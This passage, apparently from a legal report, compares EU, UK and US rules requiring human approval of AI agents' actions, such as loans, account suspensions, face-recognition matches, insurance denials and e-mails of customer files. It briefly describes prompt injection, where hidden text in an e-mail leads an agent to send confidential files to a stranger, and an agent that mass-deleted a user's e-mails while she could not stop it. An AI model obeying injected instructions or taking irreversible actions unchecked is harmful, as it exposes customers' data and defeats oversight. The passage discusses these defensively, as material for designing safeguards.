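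In 2025 legislators postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026. A federal lawsuit challenged the act, and the attorney general confirmed he would not enforce it that summer while a replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) traces the change to complaints from industry and the federal government. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it.

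The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the high-risk class. It applies when the output of automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision in one of seven fields, which include employment and lending. The output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. This test is probably wider than the similar one California abandoned, since the output doesn't have to be a key factor. The law still applies when a person makes the final decision, if the agent's recommendation helped to shape it.

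The act handles an agent with many jobs better than its predecessor did, because it separates tasks. It excludes tools used only to summarise, draft or route information for human review. It also excludes "low-stakes or routine" decisions, but only if they don't materially influence a person's access to the service, so it still covers the refusal of a $500 loan. The act doesn't cover fraud prevention. A customer in Colorado whose account was frozen for this reason would therefore have no rights under the act, although the ICO treats such a freeze as potentially significant.

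A bank that used its agent in Colorado would have to display a notice before the agent influenced any loan decision. If the decision was adverse, the bank would have 30 days to describe it to the applicant in plain language and explain the agent's part in it. An adverse decision can be a refusal or a loan on much worse terms. Lenders in the United States already send notices about refused credit under federal law, and they can use the same notice in Colorado if it contains what the state requires.

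The applicant may then ask the bank to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision. That person must be trained, have authority to change the outcome, consider the available primary evidence and "not default to the system output". But the bank owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the act doesn't define. If 200 people apply for one job and the agent's ranking influences the result, up to 199 of them could ask for a review. A small employer would surely argue that it can't reread every file. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules that implement this part of the act, and those rules may have to address that argument.

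Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the firm 60 days to fix the violation. The legislature provided $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would require an additional 0.4 of a full-time post. That is very little for a law that covers hiring and lending across a state, even though the act is in force for only half of that year.

### What adding a reviewer changes

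| | UK | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the duties apply | A decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, with no meaningful human involvement | A business makes a decision in a listed field without human involvement | Software output materially influences a decision in a listed field |
| Must a person approve first? | No, except for some decisions that use sensitive data | No, though some people can opt out of automation | No |
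| Human review afterwards | On request | On appeal, if the business offers this instead of an opt-out | On request, where commercially reasonable |
| Does a genuine reviewer beforehand remove the duties? | Yes | Yes | No |

All three allow approval requirements to vary by action for both the ranking and the refusal, but none requires this. The UK's rule on sensitive data is the main obstacle to the tier in which actions need no approval. None of the three goes as far as the state laws that allow only a human professional to make certain insurance denials.

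The last row of the table shows the source of a weakness in the UK and Californian rules. If a law applies only when no person is involved, a firm can avoid the law's duties by adding a person. A nominal reviewer looks the same on paper as a genuine one but costs far less, especially with an agent, where a developer may need only an afternoon to add an approval prompt.

Both laws specify what a human reviewer must do, so a nominal reviewer satisfies neither. Breaches are hard to detect, because a firm that believes, or claims, that its staff make the decisions will not tell applicants that software made them. The applicants then don't know that they have anything to challenge, and the regulator doesn't receive the complaints that might have exposed the practice. The employers the ICO examined could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores, though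 they may not have intended to deceive anyone. The ICO also often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the weaker candidates. It cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

A firm's temptation to pretend that a person makes its decisions depends on how much work the pretence avoids. Suppose a bank's agent proposes 200 refusals a week. An officer who spends 15 minutes on each needs 50 hours, while one who clicks "approve" every 20 seconds needs about 67 minutes. If the bank openly automates the refusals and one applicant in twenty asks for a review, the officer spends two and a half hours on reviews, and the bank has to send the explanations. Pretending therefore saves little work under the UK's new rules. In the EU, a bank with no exception to rely on is much more tempted,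 because its only alternative to 67 minutes of clicking is 50 hours of real work. Critics of the UK's wider permission to automate could easily miss that it reduces this temptation. The advantage disappears when the decision uses sensitive data, because open automation is then usually unlawful. The ICO began its study of employers before the new articles existed, so its findings can't show whether behaviour has improved.

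Colorado's act removes most of the temptation to add a person who simply approves the software's output, because it requires the notice and the later review whether or not a person approved the decision. A firm can avoid the act by having the software do less, for example by organising the files without scoring them, but not by hiring someone to agree with the scores. However, a bank whose officers study every file and sometimes overrule the agent owes the same notices as one whose officers never do, so the act gives it no reason to pay for careful review.

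## Laws that reserve a named act to a human

Courts and regulators have to work out how far software influenced a decision under Colorado's law, and how badly the decision affects someone under the GDPR. A legislature can avoid both questions by naming an act and reserving it to a human. The EU has done this for suspending a gig worker's account and for several uses of face recognition, and some American states have done it for refusing medical treatment. These rules are narrow and cover none of the bank agent's seven actions, but they show how lawmakers write action-based triggers and how well that drafting would suit an agent.

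### Suspending a worker's account

The clearest example is Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831), under which only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract. The rule protects self-employed couriers and drivers as well as employees.

The GDPR already covered some of these decisions, but drivers had to go to court to establish this. In 2021 an Amsterdam court held that Article 22 did not apply to Uber's deactivation of drivers suspected of fraud, because it accepted that staff had taken part. The city's court of appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that the staff's part was largely symbolic. Under Article 10(5) of the directive, a driver would not need to prove that losing an account is serious. The driver might still have to argue over whether a person really took the decision, because the directive doesn't define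 how much involvement that requires.

Software may still prepare the decision. Article 11 of the directive requires written reasons for suspensions that an automated system "supported", which implies that a system may recommend one. A platform's software agent could therefore collect customers' complaints, compare them with location data and draft the case for a suspension, provided a person then decides.

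Article 10(5) also covers "any other decision of equivalent detriment". If the agent shrinks a courier's delivery zone to a single street, the account remains active, but the courier's income may fall as far as it would under a suspension. This wording stops platforms from avoiding the rule by using a measure it doesn't name, but it brings back the question of how serious the outcome is. Article 10(5) is also one of the few provisions that *require* a form of action-tiered approval, since a human must take even an unnamed decision if its stakes are high enough.

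The paragraph has no exception for emergencies. If a courier's account logs in from two distant cities at three in the morning, a thief is probably using it, and the courier would want the platform to lock it at once. On a strict reading, a person must lock the account, so the platform needs someone on duty overnight. The software could demand a new password instead, but a court might regard that as a restriction too.

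#### Four countries out of 27

Governments have to turn a directive into national law. The deadline was 2 December 2026, and *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), citing a survey by the news site EUobserver, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it. About ten more countries had finished consulting or had published plans, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had counted only three countries the day before the deadline, the same ones except Lithuania.

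Germany's labour ministry had not published a draft by late September, when the chamber that represents the German states asked the federal government for a bill (Eurofound, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Unions also warn that some governments plan to weaken their existing labour laws (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, 2026).

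The delay matters because a worker generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law contains the rule. If an agent suspends a courier in Berlin today, the courier can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and ask the court to interpret German law in line with the directive, as far as the wording of that law allows. Governments that miss the deadline risk fines, but these do not restore a suspended worker's account. The clearest action-based trigger in EU law is meant to protect the roughly 43 million people in the EU who work through platforms, but it still has little force for most of them.

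### Two people before anyone acts on a match

The AI Act contains three such rules, all about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. The term does not cover a phone or door that checks whether someone is who they claim to be.

Article 14(5) requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Suppose a stadium may lawfully use such a system, and it flags a visitor as someone banned from games. The guards may not turn him away until two staff members have each compared the images. According to recital 73 in the Act's preamble, the system's operator can be one of the two, and it could be enough for the system to log both checks automatically.

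The word "separately" is important. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. If the second checker can see that the first has agreed, the figure may be much closer to one in ten. Blurred footage would mislead both checkers even if they worked separately, so the actual figure lies between the two.

The Platform Work Directive lists specific acts, whereas Article 14(5) specifies a basis for acting and covers any act that relies on it, such as refusing entry, calling the police or adding a note to a file. This is useful for agents because every tool call that relies on an unconfirmed match has to wait for confirmation, and the legislature didn't have to foresee which tools an agent might have.

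It can be hard to tell which calls rely on the unconfirmed match. An agent might store the match in its memory and refuse the same man's ticket order a week later, with no record of why. A provider could prevent this by withholding matches from the agent until two people have confirmed them, which is simpler than tracing afterwards which calls they affected.

The two-person requirement does not apply to police, migration, border control or asylum uses where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The exception therefore depends on a law, not on an officer's view of what is practical. Even so, it covers authorities that can do more harm with a mistaken match than a stadium, which can only turn the person away. The Act still forbids police to rely solely on the system's output for a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person.

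### Permission for each police search

Article 5 of the AI Act bans police from using *real-time* identification in public places, except for three purposes. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to act against a terrorist threat or an imminent threat to life or physical safety; and to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. Even these uses are lawful only in a member state that has passed a law allowing them, and only to confirm the identity of a specific person.

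Under Article 5(3), each use also needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding. The police must give reasons. The court or authority must be satisfied, from objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate and covers no more time, space or people than it has to.

The approver here is outside the organisation that wants to act, which is rare among oversight duties. It is also unusual that each approval covers a "use", meaning a whole search. One authorisation to look for an abducted child at a railway station from six until midnight could cover tens of thousands of faces, and the judge never sees the individual matches. Companies could apply the same idea to agents. A person would approve a task with a fixed purpose, period and set of people, and the agent would need fresh permission to go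 beyond those limits. This would take far less of the approver's time than confirming every step, but its safety would depend on how tight the limits are.

In an urgent case, the police may start using the system without prior approval if they request authorisation within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. But officers may already have stopped and searched the wrong person, which deletion cannot undo. The procedure therefore replaces prior approval with later review when events move quickly and mistakes are perhaps most likely. Without it, though, an abductor might escape while the police waited for authorisation.

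#### Searching recorded footage

Article 26(10) has a looser rule for *post-remote* identification, where the police run the comparison later, for example on recorded video. When they use such a system in a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of a crime, they must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need an emergency to request it afterwards, so they could routinely search first. An administrative authority may approve the search if its decision is binding and a court can review it. Unlike Article 5(3), Article 26(10) does not explicitly require that authority to be independent.

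The police need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect if it is based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Running a robber's picture from a shop camera against a database would probably qualify. Once the police have a name, they would need authorisation to trace that person through a city's recordings.

These two rules roughly rank searches by what is at stake. A live search of a public place needs permission first except in an emergency, a search of recorded footage can be approved afterwards, and the first identification of a suspect needs no permission. Because the legislature fixed this ranking in advance, an officer only has to determine which of the three applies, not how intrusive a given search is.

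#### Which of these rules apply now

Only the rule on live police searches, Article 5(3), already applies, and has done so since 2 February 2025. Articles 14(5) and 26(10) will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timetable that the Council of the EU (2026) published with the adopted amendments. The July 2026 amendments postponed these two provisions without changing their wording. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 is on the list of changes in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

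Older systems that have not been changed are exempt, so a stadium using one may never have to follow the two-person rule, and a police force may have until August 2030. Where the rule does not apply, any duty to have a person confirm a match must come from other law, such as data protection law or national police law.

### A person at the complaint stage

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires human involvement at the complaint stage. Software alone can make an online platform's initial decision to remove a post or suspend an account, but Article 20 gives users a right to complain to the platform. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide those complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Most platforms have had to comply since February 2024, but micro and small enterprises are generally exempt.

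"Supervision" is weaker than the Platform Work Directive's phrase "taken by a human being". It might allow an agent to propose an answer to every complaint while an employee monitors the queue and reads the difficult ones. An agent probably could not close a complaint that no employee had looked at, since the outcome would then rest on automated means alone. The text does not settle whether the many possible arrangements between these two are allowed.

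The same act can therefore need different approval depending on whose account it is. A person must decide before an agent suspends a courier, but an agent may suspend someone's account on a video site immediately, and a person has to become involved only if the user complains. The volume of cases explains this difference better than the loss of a courier's livelihood, which would be the usual justification. A video site could hardly have someone examine every piece of spam before removing it, while a labour platform suspends far fewer people. Some people also earn their living from videos, and the DSA lets users complain about losing the ability to make money from posts, but it still requires human involvement only after the platform has acted.

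### Software may approve, but only a clinician may refuse

Health insurers in the United States often check whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits the AI and other software they use for this from acting to "deny, delay, or modify" care for reasons of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision and consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances.

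The law does not place the same bar on approvals, so software may grant a request by itself. One sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" to clinicians, and an approval is arguably such a determination. But that sentence refers back to an older provision that reserves only denials and modifications to clinicians, so it is more convincing to read the sentence as covering only those decisions.

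The two extra verbs, "modify" and "delay", cover cases that a ban on refusals alone would miss. If a doctor asks for twelve sessions of physiotherapy and the software grants six, it has modified the request. If it never answers, it has delayed the care. The ban on delay can't sensibly prevent the software from passing a request to a clinician, since the law requires a clinician for refusals, but it should prevent the insurer from leaving the request in a queue for weeks.

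Other states have similar laws that allow software a larger or smaller role. Texas prohibits an automated system from making an adverse determination, even in part. Nebraska prohibits only adverse determinations based solely on an algorithm, so a reviewer may still consider an algorithm's recommendation. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review such a denial individually and exercise independent judgment, whether or not the insurer used AI. A federal rule for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that mainly cover older Americans, similarly requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review a denial that a plan expects to issue. State insurance laws generally do not apply to health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical costs themselves, because federal law governs those plans.

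Requiring a particular person to approve a decision does not guarantee that they review it carefully. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out the claims and the doctors signed the refusals in batches, so a licensed physician formally made every decision. Cigna replied that the process covered routine tests patients had already had, and that it helped doctors get paid faster. California's list of what the clinician must consider partly addresses this problem, because considering a medical history takes longer than a second, but the law sets no minimum time.

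### Approval that depends on the direction of the act

Under the Californian rule, software can assess a patient's request, and a person is needed only if the answer is no. An agent can check this as soon as it has an answer, so nobody has to measure the stakes or reversibility of the decision. Similarly, under the Platform Work Directive, only a human may close a courier's account, but software may open or restore one.

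Clinicians save a lot of time if they read only the possible refusals. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests a week and its software would approve 850 of them. At ten minutes each, reading the remaining 150 would take clinicians 25 hours, compared with about 167 hours for all 1,000.

The rule also requires a human to review refusals, where the insurer has the least reason to look for mistakes. If the software wrongly approves a treatment, the insurer loses money and will want to find the fault. A wrongful refusal saves the insurer money, and the patient may be too ill to contest it. Since a refusal now takes a clinician's time and an approval doesn't, the rule encourages insurers to approve doubtful requests. Patients may welcome that, but it raises everyone's premiums, and an unnecessary operation can injure someone.

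For the bank's loans, a directional rule would let the agent grant credit but require a loan officer to make any refusal (C). This is simpler than asking which refusals are borderline, and it would suit an applicant with a deadline better than a review afterwards. The automated approvals would still need an exception under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR. A borrower who is approved but can't repay may also end up worse off than one whom the bank refused.

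Whether acting or refusing is safer also depends on the kind of action. Refusing someone credit or medical care harms that person. With the deleted table (F) and the e-mailed file (D), the damage comes from going ahead, and the bank can nearly always delete or send something later. Neither choice is safe for the €480 payment (E), because sending it may enrich a fraudster and blocking it may leave a customer's rent unpaid. A single rule for all agents, such as "ask before refusing" or "ask before acting", would be wrong for several of these jobs, so the legislature has to choose the rule for each act it names.

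### The provisions compared

| Provision | Act named | Who must approve | How many people | Before or after | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(3) | Each police use of real-time identification in a public place | A court or independent administrative authority | One authority | Before | In urgent cases, police may start and request authorisation within 24 hours |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Any action or decision based on a remote biometric match | People with competence, training and authority | At least two | Before | Police, migration, border and asylum uses where a law considers the check disproportionate |
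| AI Act, Article 26(10) | Use of later identification in a targeted police search for a suspect or convicted person | A court, or an administrative authority subject to judicial review | One authority | Before, or on a request made within 48 hours | Initial identification of a potential suspect |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | Restricting, suspending or ending a worker's account or contract, or anything equally harmful | A human being | One | Before | None in the paragraph |
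| DSA, Article 20(6) | Deciding a user's complaint, for example about a removed post or suspended account | Qualified staff, as supervisors | Not specified | After the removal or suspension | Micro and small enterprises, generally |
| California, SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or modifying care for reasons of medical necessity | A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional | One | Before | Approvals |

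### What a named act needs, and what an agent offers

These rules depend on an act that people and software can recognise before it happens. Legislatures chose acts that organisations already treated as separate steps. A labour platform has a function for suspending accounts, an insurer issues a formal refusal, and a face-recognition system reports a match. A company can put a block at that step, and an inspector can later check whether anyone bypassed it.

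An agent with a few specific tools meets this condition well. If a platform's agent can suspend couriers only by calling one function, the software around the agent can hold every such call until a manager decides. The condition is harder to meet when the agent can write and run code, because it might change a courier's status directly in the database without calling the function. Article 10(5) would still apply, because it covers the suspension however it comes about, but the block on the function would not stop it. The platform would have to remove the agent's direct access to the database or put a second block there.

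The name of the tool is often not enough to identify a reserved act. Software can easily recognise "sending an e-mail", but a rule that covered every e-mail would make the agent useless. Software can single out the e-mail to the accountant by also checking that the recipient is outside the bank and that the attachment is a customer's file. It can check other facts in the same way, such as whether a payee is new or a table belongs to the live database.

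The code change (G) has no such convenient fact. The same command can correct a spelling mistake or stop every payment the bank makes, depending on what the code does. A legislature could name "any change to a payment system" and accept that staff will approve many harmless changes. The complaint summary (A) raises the opposite problem, since the agent may write hundreds a day and almost none would justify an approval.

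A named-act rule also needs an approver whom the agent can find. This is straightforward where the law names a profession or an authority, such as a physician or a judge. The Platform Work Directive requires only "a human being", so the platform has to decide which employee that is. A company's agent may need approval from a recruiter, a loan officer and a database administrator in one morning, but by default its approval prompts go to whoever started the session. That employee may not know whether a database table is safe to delete.

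The approver must be available too. The urgency procedure for police searches exists because a judge may not answer in time, and most companies are worse staffed at night than a court with a duty judge. An agent can wait if the only consequence is a late e-mail. When waiting is harmful, as with the stolen courier account, the rule has to either require someone to be on call or allow software to take a temporary measure alone.

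## General data protection duties that reach actions outside Article 22

The bank's e-mail to an outside accountant (D) is processing of personal data, even though it isn't a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR and isn't covered by the laws that reserve a named act to a human. Processing covers almost anything done with information about an identifiable person, such as reading, storing, disclosing or erasing it. Any processing triggers three general duties, and a fourth applies when the risk is likely to be high. None of the four mentions human oversight, but they require more as the risk to people grows, and for a risky enough action a person's approval may be the only adequate measure.

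### Four duties that never mention oversight

Article 24 requires a controller to take technical and organisational measures that suit the risk, and to be able to show that its processing complies with the GDPR. The risks include financial loss, identity theft and discrimination, so the duty covers both the €480 payment (E) and the customer's file.

Article 25 requires the controller, here the bank, to build data protection into the processing from the start, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act puts the duty of design on the software company. So if the bank needs the agent to pause before it sends a file, it has to choose a product that can pause. Article 25 also comes closest of these provisions to requiring approval, because by default personal data must not become accessible to an indefinite number of people "without the individual's intervention". That would stop an agent from publishing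 a customer's details on the bank's website, but it does not cover an e-mail to one accountant.

Article 32 requires security against accidental loss and disclosure as well as attacks, so it covers an agent's own mistakes. According to the German trade journal Datenschutz PRAXIS (2026), the security must be appropriate, not perfect. The appropriate level depends on the risk, the state of the art, the cost and the particular processing, and the controller has to reassess it when attacks change. If the software company hosts the agent and handles the data on the bank's behalf, Article 32 binds that company too.

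Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. According to the AEPD, using an agent doesn't always require an assessment, and the same agent may need one for some tasks but not others. If the risk would remain high despite the planned measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before starting.

These articles allow action-tiered approval but don't require it, because the bank may use any other measure that protects people equally well. The bank must still prove that its measures were adequate. In a 2024 case, an electronics shop's staff had mistakenly handed one customer's contract papers to another. The CJEU held that the mistake did not by itself show that the shop's measures were inadequate, but that the shop had to prove they were adequate. A single wrong e-mail from the bank's agent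 would likewise not prove a breach of Article 32, but the bank would have to explain why it had let the agent send customers' files unchecked.

### The AEPD's approval points

In February 2026, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) published guidance on AI agents. According to Pliauškaitė in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, no European data protection authority had covered the subject so fully before. The AEPD calls actions like the e-mail to the accountant "other automated actions", and expects controllers to plan from the design stage how they could reverse some of them.

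Besides any limits that users set, the guidance recommends human approval for high-impact actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. High-impact actions include final decisions in fields such as healthcare and law, editing sensitive data, doing anything that could create legal liability, and using a person's login details found in the agent's memory. Software can recognise irreversible actions much more easily than high-impact ones, because deleting, sending and paying each usually correspond to a particular tool.

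Unusual behaviour is a different sort of trigger because it depends on what the agent normally does. One of the AEPD's examples is an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. Such a check can catch actions nobody thought to list, but it needs a record of normal behaviour, which a newly installed agent doesn't have.

A separate recommendation fits action D more closely. Where necessary, the controller should require an express action by the user before an agent sends personal data to third parties or sends data in bulk. The recommendation applies whether or not the bank could get the data back.

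The AEPD also wants the controller to decide how much autonomy the agent has in each processing operation, and to justify and document that decision. Low-risk operations could run by themselves, while high-risk ones would need detailed human intervention. An agent might therefore use the same messaging tool freely to send reminders of branch opening hours, but need approval to send anything from a loan file. If an operation could greatly affect people's rights, the controller may consider having two people check it.

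Human approval is only one of the measures in the guidance. Others limit which tools an agent can call, check the details of each call, or halt the agent automatically when it starts copying data in bulk. The AEPD also lists shifting all responsibility onto users or human supervisors as a threat. A bank that gave its agent access to every customer file and relied on a clerk to catch mistakes would follow the advice on approval but ignore much of the rest.

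### The rule of 2

The guidance also includes a simple test called the "rule of 2", which began in 2021 as advice on browser security and which several authors have since adapted to agents. An agent should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive information and the power to act without supervision. It may have any two of these, on a condition:

- If it handles untrusted input and sensitive information, it may take no action with an effect inside or outside the organisation without human supervision.
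- If it handles sensitive information and acts by itself, the organisation must be able to guarantee the integrity and security of its input.
- If it handles untrusted input and acts by itself, it must have no access to sensitive information or personal data.

The AEPD illustrates the danger with an agent that answers e-mail automatically. Anyone can write to it, and a message may contain hidden text that the language model treats as an instruction (prompt injection). If the agent can also open confidential files and send replies, a stranger may be able to obtain a file by e-mailing the right instruction. Removing the agent's exposure to strangers' messages, its access to confidential files or its ability to send replies prevents this.

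The bank's agent has all three, since it reads the complaints inbox, opens customers' files and sends e-mail. A human would have to supervise its actions unless the bank cut it off from the inbox or the files. The law firm Linklaters, in *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD*, describes human approval as one possible constraint among several. Another firm, Freshfields, summarises the rule as a ban on combining the three "without human oversight", which could mean less than approval. The difference matters for the complaint summary (A), because the complaint comes from outside and contains personal data, and filing the summary has an effect inside the bank. If the rule requires approval, the bank has to approve every summary, and nothing that starts in the inbox can stay in the free tier.

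A looser reading of supervision makes better sense for an agent that can only save summaries to one internal folder, because it can't do much for an attacker and staff will see a strange summary when they open it. But supervision can prevent theft by e-mail only if a person must approve each e-mail before it leaves the bank.

The rule is meant to stop attackers, so it doesn't prevent ordinary errors. If an employee tells the agent to send a file to an accountant, the agent may pick the wrong accountant from the address book even though the input was trustworthy and the configuration complied with the rule. The AEPD calls the rule a minimum focused on cybersecurity and adds other concerns, such as whether the data are accurate and whether the agent uses more data than it needs.

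### An impact assessment for the accountant's e-mail

Suppose a customer writes to the bank and asks it to send last year's account statement to her accountant. The agent reads the message, opens her file, takes the accountant's address from the message, attaches the whole file and sends it.

The bank would probably need an impact assessment for this, because it uses a new technology on financial data that a criminal could use for payment fraud. The new technology and the type of data are two of the nine signs of high risk listed in European guidelines, and two signs are normally enough to require an assessment.

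Article 35 requires the assessment to describe the processing and its purpose, and to consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. The accountant needs only one statement, so sending the whole file fails this test before anyone considers who should approve it. In a similar example from the AEPD, an agent has to find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the entire list or ask the organiser about that one person.

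The bank then has to assess the risks to the customer and choose measures against them. A year of card payments can reveal visits to a clinic or donations to a political party, and if a stranger reads about them, the bank cannot undo the disclosure. The table lists the main ways such a disclosure could happen.

| What could go wrong | A technical measure | What a member of staff could add |
|---|---|---|
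| The agent uses the wrong address | Send only to addresses the customer has confirmed | Notice an address that doesn't match the accountant's name |
| The agent attaches too much, or another customer's file | Let the tool attach only statements, and check the customer number | Open the attachment and look |
| Somebody else wrote the request | Ask the customer to confirm it in the banking app | Telephone the customer |
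| Hidden text in the message redirects the file | Prevent the message from setting the address | Compare the request with the e-mail the agent is about to send |

The technical measures are enough in most cases. The bank could also send a link that requires a login, which would make an otherwise irreversible action partly reversible, because staff could cancel the link until somebody opened it. Approval is most useful when these measures aren't enough, such as for a new recipient or a request for an unusual document.

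If the bank sends 400 such e-mails a month and each takes three minutes to check, approving them all takes 20 hours. If 360 go to addresses that customers have already confirmed, approving only the other 40 takes two hours. The bank would have to justify in its assessment leaving the 360 unchecked. The confirmed address and the restricted attachment are good reasons for doing so.

The customer may be a better approver than any employee, since she knows who her accountant is and whether she sent the request. Her confirmation in the app isn't oversight by the bank's staff, but Articles 24, 25 and 32 don't require the approver to work for the controller. The confirmation would show that the right file was attached only if she could also see the attachment.

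If a file still reaches a stranger, the bank normally has 72 hours from discovering it to notify the data protection authority, and must also tell the customer if the risk to her is high. The authority could then ask for the impact assessment. If the bank had listed staff approval among its measures and later switched it off to save time, it would find that decision hard to defend.

### How much weight the guidance carries

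The AEPD can fine organisations under the GDPR, but an organisation does not breach the GDPR merely by leaving out a measure suggested in the AEPD's guidance. Courts and other countries' authorities may also disagree with the AEPD about which measures the risk requires.

Even so, an investigator would probably assess a bank against the list. Articles 25 and 32 refer to the state of the art, so a bank can hardly argue that approval before irreversible actions was an unknown idea when a regulator had published it. Breaches of Articles 25, 32 and 35 can lead to fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 24 carries no fine of its own, so an authority would have to base a fine on another provision.

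The yardstick is more persuasive if other authorities use it too, and two French bodies come close. CIANum and CNIL's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a joint note by France's advisory council on AI and its data protection authority, suggests ranking the actions an agent can take on each connected service by risk. The ranking would depend on whether an action reads, changes, deletes or sends data, and on the kind of data involved, such as health or financial data. A person could then be required to approve the riskier actions before the agent carries them out, and users could choose which actions need their approval. The note also recommends a stop button, and describes how an employee of a large technology company struggled to halt her agent remotely while it deleted many of her work e-mails. Requiring her approval before the mass deletion would have helped her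 more, because she couldn't reach a stop button in time.

The French wording is tentative too. The note presents requiring a human to approve the most critical decisions as a way to reconcile agents with the law, and calls for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) to issue recommendations specific to agents. The national authorities had therefore not yet agreed on a common list.

The EDPB and the European Commission plan joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. CIANum and CNIL expected these guidelines by the end of 2026. The EDPB is also preparing a template for impact assessments, according to its *Making GDPR compliance easier through new initiatives*. It has not announced a template with a line for each type of action, which would do much to spread approval by action. The EDPB also commissioned *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), a report on language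 models whose worked cases include an assistant for travel and schedules. The report carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily the Board's.

Germany's authorities have concentrated on how AI systems retrieve information. The DSK's *Datenschutzkonferenz veröffentlicht Orientierungshilfe zu KI-Systemen mit Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) announced 18 pages of joint guidance on systems in which a language model searches selected sources before it answers. The guidance is more relevant to the files the bank's agent opens than to the e-mails it sends.

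The EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, agrees with the AEPD on the principle. Its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025) describes people as future "shepherds of AI agents" but proposes no approval points. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends oversight in proportion to risk, and independent checks by more than one person for high-stakes decisions such as withdrawing funds. The checklist is for self-assessment, and the EDPS expressly leaves open where the law makes oversight compulsory. But it also warns that a system which often needs human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm is badly designed and should not be put into use.

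The warning doesn't rule out frequent approval, because an action that needs approval doesn't necessarily need correction. The important measure is how often the approver refuses. If a clerk checks 100 outgoing e-mails and stops one, approval is a sensible precaution against a rare mistake. If the clerk stops 30, the bank should withdraw the agent from that task and repair it, because a tired clerk will miss some of the bad e-mails.

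### The deleted table

The GDPR duties do not apply to the deletion of the production table (F), because the table holds exchange rates and no information about an identifiable person. BLM's *Datenschutzrechtliche Anforderungen an den Einsatz von KI* (2026), a leaflet from Bavaria's media regulator, explains that data protection law does not apply where an AI system processes no personal data, and mentions software code as a possible example. The bank still can't treat the whole agent as exempt, because the law applies to the processing and the agent handles personal data in its other jobs.

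The AEPD lists permanent deletion among the actions that should need approval, but the same guidance excludes agents that process no personal data. So if an agent deletes a table of customers' addresses and a table of exchange rates with the same command, these duties can support an approval step only for the addresses, even if losing the exchange rates would cost more.

Article 32 narrows the exemption because it also covers the availability and resilience of systems that process personal data. Suppose the deleted table contains only branch codes, but the banking app needs them to display an account. Customers then can't reach their own data, so the bank's failure to guard the table raises a question of security under the GDPR. The code change (G) raises the same question more directly, since the payment system holds customers' data.

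## Payments and software changes: approval each time, with thresholds

Two sets of EU financial rules directly cover the payment (E), the deleted table (F) and the code change (G), which fit badly under the AI Act and only partly under the GDPR. One requires customers to approve electronic payments, and the other requires financial firms to approve changes to their computer systems. Legislators drafted both without AI agents in mind, and both apply equally whether an employee or an agent prepares the payment or change.

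### One amount, one payee

Article 97 of the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires banks and other payment providers to use *strong customer authentication* when a customer accesses her account online, initiates an electronic payment, or does anything else remotely that carries a risk of fraud. She must prove who she is with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something only she knows, such as a password; something only she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint.

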